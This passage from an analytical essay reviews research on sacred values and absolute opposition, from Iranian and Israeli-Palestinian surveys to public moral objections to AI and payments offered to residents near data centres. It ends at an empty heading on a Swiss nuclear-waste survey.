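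The effect was smaller in the follow-up. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians at home and abroad, most of them young, male and university-educated. Of these, 1,418 were asked about nuclear energy and the other 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the UN. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others read that it would face further sanctions if it refused.

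| Survey | People | Absolutists | Anger among absolutists when the deal added money or threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme, 2009 (money only) | 75 | 8 (11%) | Rose very sharply |
| Nuclear energy, 2010 | 1,418 | 193 (14%) | Rose modestly |
| Nuclear weapons, 2010 | 579 | 75 (13%) | No detectable change |

In the 2009 survey, the gap in predicted anger among absolutists was 4.65 standard deviations, which is very large, but for nuclear energy in 2010 the published figures imply a gap of about 0.4. Absolutists also approved of the deal less when it came with money or threats, but that result is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04, or 0.08 on a two-tailed test). Iranians who were not absolutists didn't react to the offers either way, unlike the settlers and students who had softened.

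The researchers found no significant difference between people who read about the $40 billion and those who read about sanctions, so they combined the two groups. The study is therefore better evidence that some kind of outside pressure backfires than that payments in particular do. The results didn't change when the researchers accounted for how misleading participants rated each deal, which is evidence against the explanation that absolutists simply suspected a trick.

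Material offers backfired over nuclear energy but not over nuclear weapons, though this contrast is uncertain. When Dehghani and colleagues tested directly whether the backfire differed between the two, the difference fell just short of significance for anger (p = 0.07) and was far from significant for approval (p = 0.55). The weapons survey had only 75 absolutists, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss. If the contrast is real, a plausible explanation is that participants were more likely to regard nuclear energy than nuclear weapons as a religious duty, as having national value and as necessary for Iran to be treated with respect. Many religious leaders had also declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden.

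Absolutists were more common inside Iran than among Iranians abroad (15% versus 10%), and tended to be more religious and closer to the regime. Iran's leaders had spent years presenting the programme as an inalienable right and comparing the dispute to the struggle to nationalise the country's oil. Their rhetoric may have made the programme sacred to some people, but people who already saw it as sacred may also have been drawn to the regime. If rhetoric can make a programme sacred, a government that described AI as a matter of national sovereignty might create absolutists among people who want to build it.

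Yet the same leaders who said they would "never ever" compromise made a deal in 2015, accepting strict limits on Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement let Iran keep enriching uranium, so the government could say it had limited its use of the right to enrich without giving up the right itself. One agreement can't refute a survey of the public, but it shows that leaders can call a technology non-negotiable and still accept limits on it in exchange for material benefits.

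### Turning down real money

Personal values are easier to test with real stakes than peace deals are. Berns, Bell and colleagues, including Ginges and Atran, paid people to sign statements that contradicted their beliefs and scanned the brains of 32 of them (*The price of your soul*, 2012).

Participants lay in the scanner and read 124 short statements, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You believe in God". The statements came in 62 opposing pairs, and participants then chose the one in each pair that was true of them. After the scan, they learned that they could sell their choices. For each one, they could name a price from $1 to $100 or decline to sell. They rolled dice to get a number up to 100, and if it was higher than their price, they sold the statement for that many dollars. Finally, they signed a list of their statements, with each one they had sold replaced by its opposite.

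This kind of auction gives people a reason to be honest, because the price they name determines only whether they sell, and a dice roll determines how much they get. On average, participants put 59% of their choices up for sale. Berns and colleagues treated the rest as sacred. Participants said they had based those choices on right and wrong 73% of the time, compared with 28% for the choices they would sell. When the researchers asked about the sacred choices again 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer 96% of the time.

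The scans showed more activity for the unsold values in the left temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that was also more active when people chose by right and wrong. Activity was also higher in a part of the left prefrontal cortex that earlier research links to recalling rules. Two areas linked to weighing costs and benefits were more active for the values people would sell. Participants did not yet know about the auction, so they can't have been thinking about prices. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules instead of calculating their worth.

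That fits the view of a sacred value as a rule, but activity in a brain area is indirect evidence of how someone is reasoning, because the same area can have several functions. The orbitofrontal cortex, a third area that the researchers had linked to costs and benefits, showed no difference. Someone may also recall a rule that they originally adopted because of its consequences. For example, a person who has concluded that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone might now just think "nobody should build it", and a scan would not show how they reached that view.

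The auction is also weak evidence about serious offers. Participants received the average over all 62 items, so even a sale at $100 added only about $1.60 to their pay. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low but argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because fewer and fewer people named prices as the sums approached $100. That may be right about a limit of $200, but it's hard to extend to a life-changing sum. People were also more willing to sell than their answers to hypothetical questions had suggested. The comparison isn't exact, because the hypothetical questions were about really changing a belief or behaviour and the auction required only a signature, but it is a reason to be cautious about refusals in surveys.

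The experiment also did not test whether offers backfire, since nobody raised a price to see whether participants became angrier. The closest result is that the right amygdala, which is involved in emotional arousal, responded most to statements that contradicted values the person had not sold.

Later scanning studies recruited people for their extreme views, as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out, so their results may not apply to other people. In one of them, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate became less willing to fight and die for both sacred and ordinary values after learning that their peers were less willing. Sheikh and colleagues, however, had reported that Palestinians with sacred values were harder to sway with other people's opinions. Peers may be able to change how far people will go for a value without changing the value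 itself.

### Has anyone else found a backfire?

The 2011 article by Ginges and colleagues lists several replications, including the Iranian work. In another, Indonesian students at Islamic boarding schools became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when offered a material incentive, as Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports. The article also lists research in India on Muslims' views of Kashmir and Hindus' views of the Babri Mosque, a site that both religions claim.

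These studies cover three countries and very different issues, which counts in the theory's favour. But Ginges and Atran ran the Indonesian study, and Douglas Medin, who worked with them on the 2007 experiments, co-wrote the Indian one. All three worked on both Iranian papers. No team without ties to this network appears to have published a direct replication. Any habits the researchers share in how they word the deals or choose which comparisons to report could therefore affect the entire literature. The lack of an independent replication isn't evidence that the effect is false, and surveys of settlers, refugees and militants are difficult to arrange.

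Other teams have studied payments for accepting unwanted facilities, but the people in those studies were reacting to something that would be built near their homes. The closest independent evidence from a peace process comes from Cyprus, where money for individuals raised support for a settlement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots, according to a study cited in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025). This average increase could hide a backfire among a few absolutists, but it rules out the simpler claim that money reduces support for peace deals in general.

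### Fifty-five deals that both peoples preferred

Cavatorta and colleagues looked for a zone of possible agreement between Israelis and Palestinians. In spring 2022, they surveyed 1,197 Palestinians in person and 679 Israelis online, with samples built to represent each population. They described a peace deal as a set of eight issues, each of which could either stay as it was or change in a specified way, giving 256 possible deals. The changes included an end to settlement building, an independent Palestinian state, free movement without checkpoints, and Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people.

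256 deals are too many to rank, so each person ranked eight, shown on cards or a screen, and then placed the status quo among them. The researchers chose the sets of eight to separate the effect of each change from the others. If people consistently rank deals with free movement above similar deals without it, they must value free movement.

To put numbers on this, Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that the value of a deal is the sum of the values of its changes:

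V = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Each x is 1 if that issue changes and 0 if it stays the same, so the status quo has a value of zero. Each b is how much people like or dislike the change. The researchers treated a ranking as a series of choices, with the person picking the best card, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of picking deal j from the cards available is

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(V) over those cards

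If one deal scores one unit higher than another, for example, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the values of b to the actual rankings, separately for Israelis and Palestinians, and used them to score all 256 deals. A deal is in the zone of possible agreement if its score is above zero for both groups.

Both Israelis and Palestinians would prefer 55 of the deals to the present situation. All 55 include recognition, which Israelis cared about most. The deal with the greatest joint gain combines recognition with free movement, open access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. It would still be far from a final peace, since it leaves settlement building, Israeli military control and the status of Jerusalem as they are.

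The method relies on people making trade-offs. Someone who would never accept a divided Jerusalem can rank every deal that divides it below the status quo card, but the formula treats that refusal as a strong dislike, which enough benefits elsewhere in the deal could outweigh. Averaging hides the refusal further. Suppose 80 people in 100 gain one unit from a deal and 20 absolutists lose three. The average gain is 0.2 units, so the deal falls inside the zone, even though a fifth of the population might fight it. A quarter of Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. Some may have been absolutists, but their rankings would look the same as those of people who just disliked the eight deals on offer.

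The zone was also smaller for Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim. Cavatorta and colleagues found fewer than 30 acceptable deals for this group, compared with 99 for other Israelis. All of the data come from before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and the researchers do not claim that the same 55 deals would be acceptable today.

These results mostly don't contradict the backfire experiments, because the studies tested different things. None of the 256 deals included a cash payment, so they couldn't show whether one would backfire. The right of return was not among the eight issues either, although 78% of Palestinians in a representative survey by Sheikh and colleagues had said that no benefit or loss could justify compromising on it. Ginges and colleagues also asked Palestinians to "give up" a right, whereas most of the cards described practical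 arrangements that someone might accept for now without renouncing anything.

The findings are in tension on one point, recognition of Israel. It was a taboo concession in the 2007 experiments, and many students were furious about it, but in 2022 people in Gaza on average counted it in a deal's favour. The samples help to explain the difference, since half of the earlier students supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad, while the later survey represented the general population. The difference also suggests that what activists hold sacred can be a poor guide to the wider public's views.

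Atran's latest survey supports the same conclusion. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, his team surveyed 500 people in Gaza. About a fifth were devoted actors, who considered rule by Islamic law sacred and whose identities were fused with Palestine. Yet most of the 500 thought the realistic and acceptable outcome was something short of eliminating Israel.

Atran does disagree with others about what negotiators should do. He quotes the political scientist Stephen Walt, who advises avoiding "indivisible" moral disputes and bargaining over territory, resources and power. Atran thinks negotiators should engage with each side's sacred values directly, because doing so can make agreement on material issues possible. The 55 deals give each view some support. The most popular one leaves out the hardest territorial questions, as Walt would recommend, but every deal in the zone includes recognition,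 a symbolic concession by Palestinians that brings Israelis no money or land.

The same split between absolutists and the rest of the public could occur over AI. If a dividend from AI profits pleased most people but enraged a tenth of them, a poll that reported only the average would make the dividend look like a success. Researchers could test for this split by combining the two methods. They would add cash to the list of things a deal might contain, ask separately who would refuse a deal no matter what benefit it offered, and compare how those people and everyone else rank the deals that include cash.

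## How much public opposition to AI is absolute?

In surveys, only a minority of Americans oppose any given everyday use of AI, such as AI-generated art or legal tools, but most of those opponents say no benefit would change their minds. Researchers know much less about opposition to superhuman AI. Nearly two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters they would stop its development, at least for now, but it is unclear how many would change their minds if developers proved it safe.

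### Moral objections to AI products

The most direct evidence is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Oldemburgo de Mello, Cote and colleagues ran four studies on whether people object to AI on principle or for practical reasons. They first analysed moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained at least as much of it as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, which have long faced moral opposition. Moral language about AI surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT. However, these results describe what journalists wrote, and a headline containing moral language may condemn AI, defend it or report a lawsuit about it.

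The team then asked representative samples of Americans about several applications, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the application. Most opponents said they would oppose the application no matter how great its benefits or how small its harms. Most also said that how much it was used made no difference, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it.

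Whether opposition is absolute seems to depend on the application. In an earlier version of the paper, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth application, chatbots. Chatbots are probably the application that most respondents had tried, so experience may make opposition less absolute, though people who dislike AI on principle may also avoid trying it.

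Absolutists can't outnumber opponents, so they made up at most 44% of respondents for the least popular application and at most 6% for the most popular. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, despite being loud.

People who objected to one application tended to object to the others too. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which looks for hidden variables that could explain why certain answers go together, and found that a single variable fitted best. They interpret it as a general moral sentiment about AI. On their account, people have this sentiment before they form arguments about particular risks. They add that people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them.

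That interpretation is plausible, but the data also fit others. A single variable would also fit if people differed mainly in how much they trust AI companies, because someone who distrusts them has a reason to object to all their products. The practical reasons may also be sincere. An illustrator who says that AI art takes work from illustrators is describing a consequence, and would say the same thing whether or not it was the real reason for objecting.

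### The GM food survey behind the method

Yoel Inbar, a psychologist who worked on the AI paper, had already studied opposition to GM food in much the same way. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), Scott, Inbar and Rozin analysed answers from 859 Americans surveyed online in 2013 about "genetically engineering plants and animals". Participants could agree or disagree with "I do not oppose this" and with three other statements, which the researchers adapted from Baron and Spranca's work on protected values.

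| Sign of an absolute objection | Statement (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Consequence insensitivity | It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" |
| Quantity insensitivity | Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much |
| Universalism | It would be "wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong" |

Scott and colleagues classified opponents as absolutists if they agreed with the first statement. They excluded 56 people who said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited. Of the rest, 64% were opposed, and 71% of those opponents were absolutists, or 46% of the remaining sample. The choice of statement made little difference, because 80% of participants gave the same answer to all three. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reported higher shares in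 Europe, where 87.4% of opponents in Germany and 93.1% in France said they would prohibit genetic engineering regardless of risks and benefits.

If 71% of the opponents of each AI application were absolutists too, absolutists would make up about 4% of the public for the most popular application and 31% for the least popular. So AI products probably face less absolute opposition than GM food did in 2013, mainly because fewer people oppose them.

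The same participants also answered these questions about "fishing in a way that leads to the death of dolphins", and 72% counted as absolutists. Few of them can have thought hard about what they would give up to save a dolphin, so the questions probably label many people who only strongly disapprove of something as absolutists.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, object that the survey measured "empty absolutism", a forecast about an imaginary situation. They ask whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but their opposition still rests on the harm to children. They can't imagine a version of it that does good. Opponents of GM food mostly believe it is dangerous, so they may likewise ignore the instruction to imagine the risks are minor.

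Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data and found that perceived risk was the best predictor of how strictly absolutists wanted governments to restrict GM food. It predicted absolutists' views somewhat better than other people's (a regression coefficient of 0.56 against 0.41, where zero would mean no relationship). If absolutists ignored consequences, perceived risk should not predict their views.

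This doesn't prove that beliefs about risk drive the opposition. Scott and colleagues point out that such beliefs may result from an existing attitude, and someone who finds GM food repugnant may be quick to believe that it causes cancer. But the reanalysis does make it hard to take the survey answers literally. Everyone in the absolutist group had said that genetic engineering should be prohibited whatever the risks, yet those who saw more danger wanted more restriction.

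People counted as absolutists in these surveys may be unmoved by any safety evidence but still open to a different kind of argument. A later talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported that opponents of GM food responded specifically to moral counter-arguments.

### Do people act on these objections?

The fourth study in the AI paper partly addresses the objection that surveys record only what people say. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues returned to participants from two of their surveys 75 and 573 days later and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation in participants' earlier moralization scores. If that drop is proportional across the range, someone one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six people) would use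 AI about a third as much as someone one standard deviation below (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

This is better evidence than another questionnaire because people gave up a benefit, and their answers from more than a year and a half earlier helped to predict what they did. The attitude evidently lasts and affects behaviour. But the result is a gradual decline in use, whereas a rule against using AI should produce a group of people who never use it. People with moral objections might also have had less practice with AI or doubted that it would grade well.

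People can also refuse to use a product without wanting to stop everyone from making it. Many vegetarians, for example, eat no meat but don't campaign to close butchers' shops. The grading task didn't measure whether people want to stop everyone from making AI, which is the attitude that matters for a negotiation over AI policy.

### Which uses people find unacceptable

If most people judged AI by fixed rules, an application's expected risks and benefits would be poor predictors of how acceptable they find it. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) tested what predicts acceptability, using a sample of 589 Americans and 100 applications that ranged from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences.

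Each participant saw 12 applications and ticked whether each one was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. Later, they rated each application from "completely unacceptable" (1) to "completely acceptable" (7). When the researchers averaged the answers for each application, the five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between applications.

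The public as a whole cares about risk and benefit, but also about qualities such as unnaturalness and dishonesty. These are not consequences in the ordinary sense, and a safer or more useful product can still have both. For example, many lonely people might find an AI companion fake even if it comforted them perfectly.

The 91.4% figure concerns averages, which can hide absolutists, as they can in rankings of peace deals. An average rating of 3 could mean that everybody mildly dislikes an application, or that a third of people find it completely unacceptable and everyone else is neutral at 4. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between the applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. Much of the remaining variation could reflect disagreement between people.

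These results can be consistent with the idea of one general moral sentiment about AI, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues compared people with each other, while Eriksson and colleagues mostly compared applications. One person may think worse of every application than their neighbour does, and both may still agree that an AI judge is worse than an AI tutor.

### Weapons and judges

Absolute objections should be easiest to find where a machine decides who dies. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The polling company Ipsos carried it out in January 2026. Participants judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, the AI only advised in one use, acted under human control in another and acted on its own in the third.

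In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use. The researchers also measured principled opposition, the view that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held this view were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but the view had little bearing on their support for military AI in general. That support depended more on whether they thought AI was beneficial, and then on how hawkish they were on foreign policy.

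People with a firm principle applied it narrowly. They could reject a drone that chooses its own targets and still accept AI for surveillance or for advising a commander. If attitudes to superhuman AI followed the same pattern, someone might firmly oppose building it but be flexible about nearly everything else in AI policy.

The survey does not show how firmly people hold the principle. Jungherr and colleagues cite Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some opposition to autonomous weapons rests on moral conviction, while some depends on expected outcomes and how well the weapons work. Jungherr and colleagues studied only the moral opposition, and they did not test whether it would persist if people saw evidence that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

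The researchers found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity, presumably because a dangerous technology is worse when only an enemy has it. Warnings about superhuman AI could similarly make some people more eager for their own country to build it first.

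*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a registered experiment by economists at the University of Cologne and Harvard, is designed to identify people who would never accept an AI system. The plan is to randomly assign about 1,500 Americans to consider either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and either a system that acts alone or one that a human oversees. The registration, last updated in May 2026, contains no results, but researchers could adapt the method to superhuman AI.

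Participants first choose between human decision-making and an AI system that performs equally well. The researchers then improve the AI system in steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and continue up to 100% for anyone who still refuses. They do this separately for performance, equal treatment (or, for weapons, the protection of civilians) and cost. A person who rejects every improvement in all three is a "never-switcher".

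This has two advantages over asking people whether any benefit would be enough. First, participants have to consider specific benefits, which Baron and Leshner found makes some absolutists change their answers. Second, it lets Chan and Kurtis compare how many people refuse every cost saving with how many refuse every improvement in welfare, as they plan to do. Someone who would accept AI weapons to save civilians, but never to save money, is rejecting a taboo trade-off and accepting something closer to a tragic one.

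The experiment also includes a donation task that lets participants change a $100 gift to a group campaigning against the AI system they read about. Leaving the gift unchanged earns a $0.75 bonus, and doubling it earns nothing. The researchers will carry out only one randomly selected participant's choice, so doubling the gift costs a participant about a twentieth of a cent on average. Because this cost is so low, the task should be better at identifying people who care at all than people who would make a large sacrifice.

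### Superhuman AI

None of these studies covers whether anyone should build superhuman AI. General polls do, but their wording usually makes it hard to separate people who would never allow it from people who want proof of safety first.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines a conditional position with an absolute one, so we can't tell from it whether a credible safety standard could in principle satisfy most of these people or only a few.

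Support for a ban may also be conditional. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a US survey in which 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans in 2023. Some of them might have wanted a permanent ban and others a ban only until scientists knew more. In the same survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings. Feelings wouldn't necessarily make an AI more dangerous, so some of this opposition may come from concerns other than safety, such as a sense that creating sentient AI is unnatural or would be cruel to it. Evidence about safety would then have less effect on the opposition, though the survey can't show how much less.

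Opposition to an AI product can look absolute in a poll even when it depends on beliefs about safety. In polling reported in The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, 41% of respondents wanted their city or town to ban self-driving cars, and 28% wanted it to allow them. The article argues that the cars could save many lives, but the question didn't ask people to assume this. Someone who thinks the cars are unsafe and someone who would ban them even if they never crashed would both choose "ban".

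Researchers could ask people the GM food questions about superhuman AI, but only one of the three statements would work well. The statement about amount is a poor test because the number of systems makes little difference when a single one might kill everyone. The statement about universalism is also a poor test, because someone who expects a global catastrophe has good reason to oppose the project even in a country where everyone approves of it. If that country lost control of its AI, people elsewhere would die too.

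The statement about benefits and risks is more useful, because people must assume that the risks are minor when they respond to it. An opponent worried only about extinction should disagree that superhuman AI should be prohibited even if the risks are minor. But Gray and Schein's objection is especially strong here, because many opponents may find a safe version as hard to imagine as a harmless form of child prostitution. Researchers would again need to check that participants had accepted the assumption.

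There appears to be no published experiment that varies the risk, benefits or compensation attached to superhuman AI and counts the people who never change their answer. Chan and Kurtis's method would need larger improvements, since theirs stop at 100%. Making AI twice as safe would only cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5%, which few people would accept for any benefit. The risk would have to fall by factors of 10 or 100, as in Baron and Leshner's scenario about wheat regulators. The experiment should also vary compensation separately, so that refusing money doesn't count as ignoring safety.

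The sample Chan and Kurtis plan would be large enough for a first estimate. With 375 people in each group, if 10% of people would never switch, the estimate would be within about three percentage points of that share. Testing whether money angers those people would take a much larger survey, since each group would contain only about 38 of them.

So far, surveys have hardly looked for absolutists among supporters of any technology. The GM food survey could find them only among opponents, because anyone who answered "I do not oppose this" could not count as an absolutist. Surveys should also test supporters of superhuman AI, for example by asking whether they agree that governments should never prohibit AI research, no matter how great the risks and how small the benefits. Without such a test, a finding that most opponents of AI are absolutists can't show that they are less flexible than its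 supporters.

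## What happened when data-centre developers offered residents money?

In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer offered every household $10,000 if its data centre opened, and some residents called the offer a bribe. The project still hasn't won approval. But local officials had rejected it before the developer made the offer, and many opponents had ordinary reasons for refusing, such as concern about the value of their homes. In several other towns, officials accepted large payments, often over residents' objections. The best-known evidence that payment can reduce support for an unwanted facility is still a 1993 Swiss survey about nuclear waste.

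### The Hazle Township offer

NorthPoint Development wants to put 15 data-centre buildings on about 1,280 acres of Hazle Township, a former mining community. Residents of Eagle Rock Resort, a gated development above the site, realised something was happening when they heard chainsaws in late 2024, according to *'I call it a bribe'* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by eNCA. In November 2025, the township's supervisors unanimously rejected the plan in front of more than 200 residents, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch in *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025).

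In May 2026, NorthPoint offered a $30 million fund, partly to offset higher electricity bills. A month later it raised the total to $165 million. Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* gives the terms.

| Part of the package | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Household grants | $45 million | $10,000 to each eligible household once the first building has its occupancy certificate |
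| Township budget | $105 million | $7 million a year for 15 years, for things like a police force and lower rubbish-collection fees |
| Community projects | $15 million | Grants for job training, arts, recreation and youth programmes |

No household could accept or refuse this offer on its own. If the data centre opens, about 4,500 households qualify for the money, including those that fought the project, and returning the cheque wouldn't stop construction. So residents who "refused" the offer meant that the money hadn't changed their minds.

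It isn't clear how many people felt that way. Herzlich (2026), in *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built*, wrote that most residents were still pushing back. TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) says "many" were, and adds that some residents had shown interest. Both articles drew on the same Wall Street Journal story, and neither cites a poll.

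Most of the eligible residents quoted by name live in Eagle Rock, which has two golf courses and is right beside the site. They have more to lose than most people in the township and probably need the money less. Median household income in Hazle is about $60,000, so the grant would be worth two months' income to a typical household. One resident in six lives below the poverty line. Ed Parks, an Eagle Rock resident, accused NorthPoint of trying to "drive a wedge" between people like him and those who live a couple of miles away, which implies that he thinks some of his neighbours would take the deal.

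The project is now stalled. A county judge rejected NorthPoint's appeal, and the company took the case to a state court, according to the industry directory Baxtel's *Project Hazelnut*. The judge ruled that the plan had to go before the township's zoning hearing board, the radio company Audacy reports in *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*. On 8 June 2026, less than two weeks after the ruling, the supervisors paused new data-centre applications for 180 days, until early December, while officials rewrote the zoning rules (Food & Water Watch, *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months*, 2026). The court case was still unresolved in late September, and in October a few machines stood idle on the cleared land.

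The new rules could matter more than the money. According to Audacy, officials were considering a county model that keeps the largest data centres at least 2,000 feet from homes, but NorthPoint told residents that its closest building would be just over 1,500 feet from the nearest house.

### Why residents said no

Ed Negra, a retired store manager in Eagle Rock, has received four letters about the $10,000 and calls it a bribe. He told the Wall Street Journal that the offer "works the opposite way", because people start to wonder whether someone is trying to buy them. If he is right, the offer backfired, as happened among absolutists in the Israeli-Palestinian experiments. But Negra already opposed the project and was guessing about his neighbours.

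The word "bribe" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the forest isn't for sale at any price, which would suggest a sacred value, or that a company shouldn't pay voters to put pressure on the officials who decide its case. A person could hold the second view and still sell their own house to NorthPoint for a good price. Similarly, a local government can run into anti-bribery laws if it openly trades its approval of a project for benefits (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Want an animal shelter?*).

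For others, the offer was too low. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher, also calls it a bribe, but adds that it is "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his home could lose in value. If his house were worth $300,000, the grant would cover a fall of only about 3%. NorthPoint could test this objection by guaranteeing to cover any loss when nearby owners sell. If Fasnacht accepted the guarantee and dropped his opposition, that would show he had objected to the amount.

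Secrecy made the dispute worse. Residents were furious that nobody had warned them, and some suspect that NorthPoint and local officials are still hiding details. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned non-disclosure agreements between local governments and data-centre developers. The same complaint comes up elsewhere. The Daily Yonder's *Rural Wisconsin has become a hotspot for data centers* (2026) lists transparency, tax policy and utility use as the concerns that drive many rural opponents. Offering more money does little to win over someone who distrusts the company, but published contracts and independent monitoring might help.

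Annie Vinatieri came closest to an absolute refusal. She lives across the valley and is fighting a power line that would probably supply the data centre, and she said "no amount of money" could replace the beauty and tranquillity of the place. She may well mean it, but she hasn't had to turn down an offer, because she lives in a different township and isn't eligible for the grant.

### Farmers who kept their land, and farmers who sold

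Landowners have a real choice because they can refuse to sell. Darbro describes how Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare declined $26 million in early 2026 for their farmland in northern Kentucky, which a developer wanted for a 2,000-acre data centre. Few people in any study of sacred values have given up so much, so their refusal is better evidence that a value has no price than any survey answer or remark to a reporter.

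Refusing to sell a farm to a data-centre developer is evidence of attachment to the land rather than of views on AI, since a family might turn down the same sum from a shopping mall. Refusing to sell also differs from wanting to stop data centres everywhere, because an owner can keep her own farm and not object to one in the next county.

Other landowners have been eager to sell. In Salem Township, about 11 miles from the Hazle site, the company 4-3 Glennbrook Group has brought together 194 landowning families and hopes to sell their land for $1.4 billion, an average of about $7 million per family. In October 2026 the township approved a 4,500-acre data-centre district that includes their land (Bisnow 2026, *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District*). One couple there, Marilee and David Kiliti, had invited the developers in and served them deer bologna (Parker 2026, *The Americans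 Striking It Rich in the Data-Center Buildout*).

The two townships are in the same county, so local culture is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Salem families would get roughly 700 times as much as a Hazle household and could move away from the noise. Taking part was also voluntary, so anyone with a sacred attachment to their land could have stayed out.

### Deals that went through

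Many communities have made deals with data-centre developers. The table shows some of the better-documented ones.

| Place | What the community gets | How the project got through |
|---|---|---|
| Olyphant, Pennsylvania | $101 million benefits agreement | The council voted 5–2 to settle with the developer, over residents' pleas |
| Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania | $14 million benefits agreement | Supervisors voted 2–0 in favour, despite opposition |
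| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for community funds, clean energy, local hiring and yearly reports | The city negotiated a formal agreement |
| Saline Township, Michigan | A few million dollars for emergency services, farmland and other needs | The township voted no, the developer sued, and the township settled |
| Ellendale, North Dakota | A tax base projected to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million | The mayor did no formal bargaining and thinks the benefits outweigh the worries |

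The first two rows come from Bolus's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026) and WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). The rest come from Hoplamazian.

In most of these cases officials consented, which doesn't show that residents changed their minds. Money may not have been what persuaded the officials, either. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* that Saline Township had a lawsuit to settle, and that construction began weeks after the township voted the project down. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies later gave the neighbouring city of Saline $10 million for its recreation centre, including a lazy river. The mayor, Brian Marl, doesn't think the gift was "game-changing" for local feeling, and he still takes calls from people trying to stop the project. The gift seems neither to have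 won opponents over nor to have made them noticeably angrier.

Google had mixed results in Oklahoma. Sand Springs, which annexed the land for a Google data centre, negotiated tax agreements and contributions to community projects. In surrounding Osage County, a volunteer fire department rejected $250,000 from Google, more than the department's annual budget, because of the community's concerns. County commissioner Steve Talburt turned down an offer of extra money for schools or infrastructure, saying that the county "is not going to sell out."

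Talburt sounds like someone defending a sacred value, but he has other grievances. Google had pressed him to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it dropped the county from the tax deal after the commissioners pushed back. The fire department's refusal was costly, but volunteers who depend on their neighbours' goodwill might refuse a gift they privately wanted.

The form of a payment may matter as much as the amount. Stillwater, Oklahoma, gets payments in lieu of taxes from Google, and Connecticut requires qualified data centres to negotiate fees with their host towns, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). A fee required of every developer looks like a routine business cost, whereas a cheque offered during a planning dispute looks like an attempt to buy votes. Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that informal donations aren't always enforceable,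 but that officials can make binding agreements for benefits connected to the harm a project may cause. Such agreements are probably also less insulting to residents, much as Hamas leaders were more open to compensation for past losses than to payment for giving up a right.

Politicians have encouraged developers to be generous. The Maryland governor's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists", and in October 2026 President Trump said developers should pay locals. If payment becomes normal, residents may stop seeing it as a bribe and start arguing about how much they are owed.

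### The Swiss nuclear-waste survey

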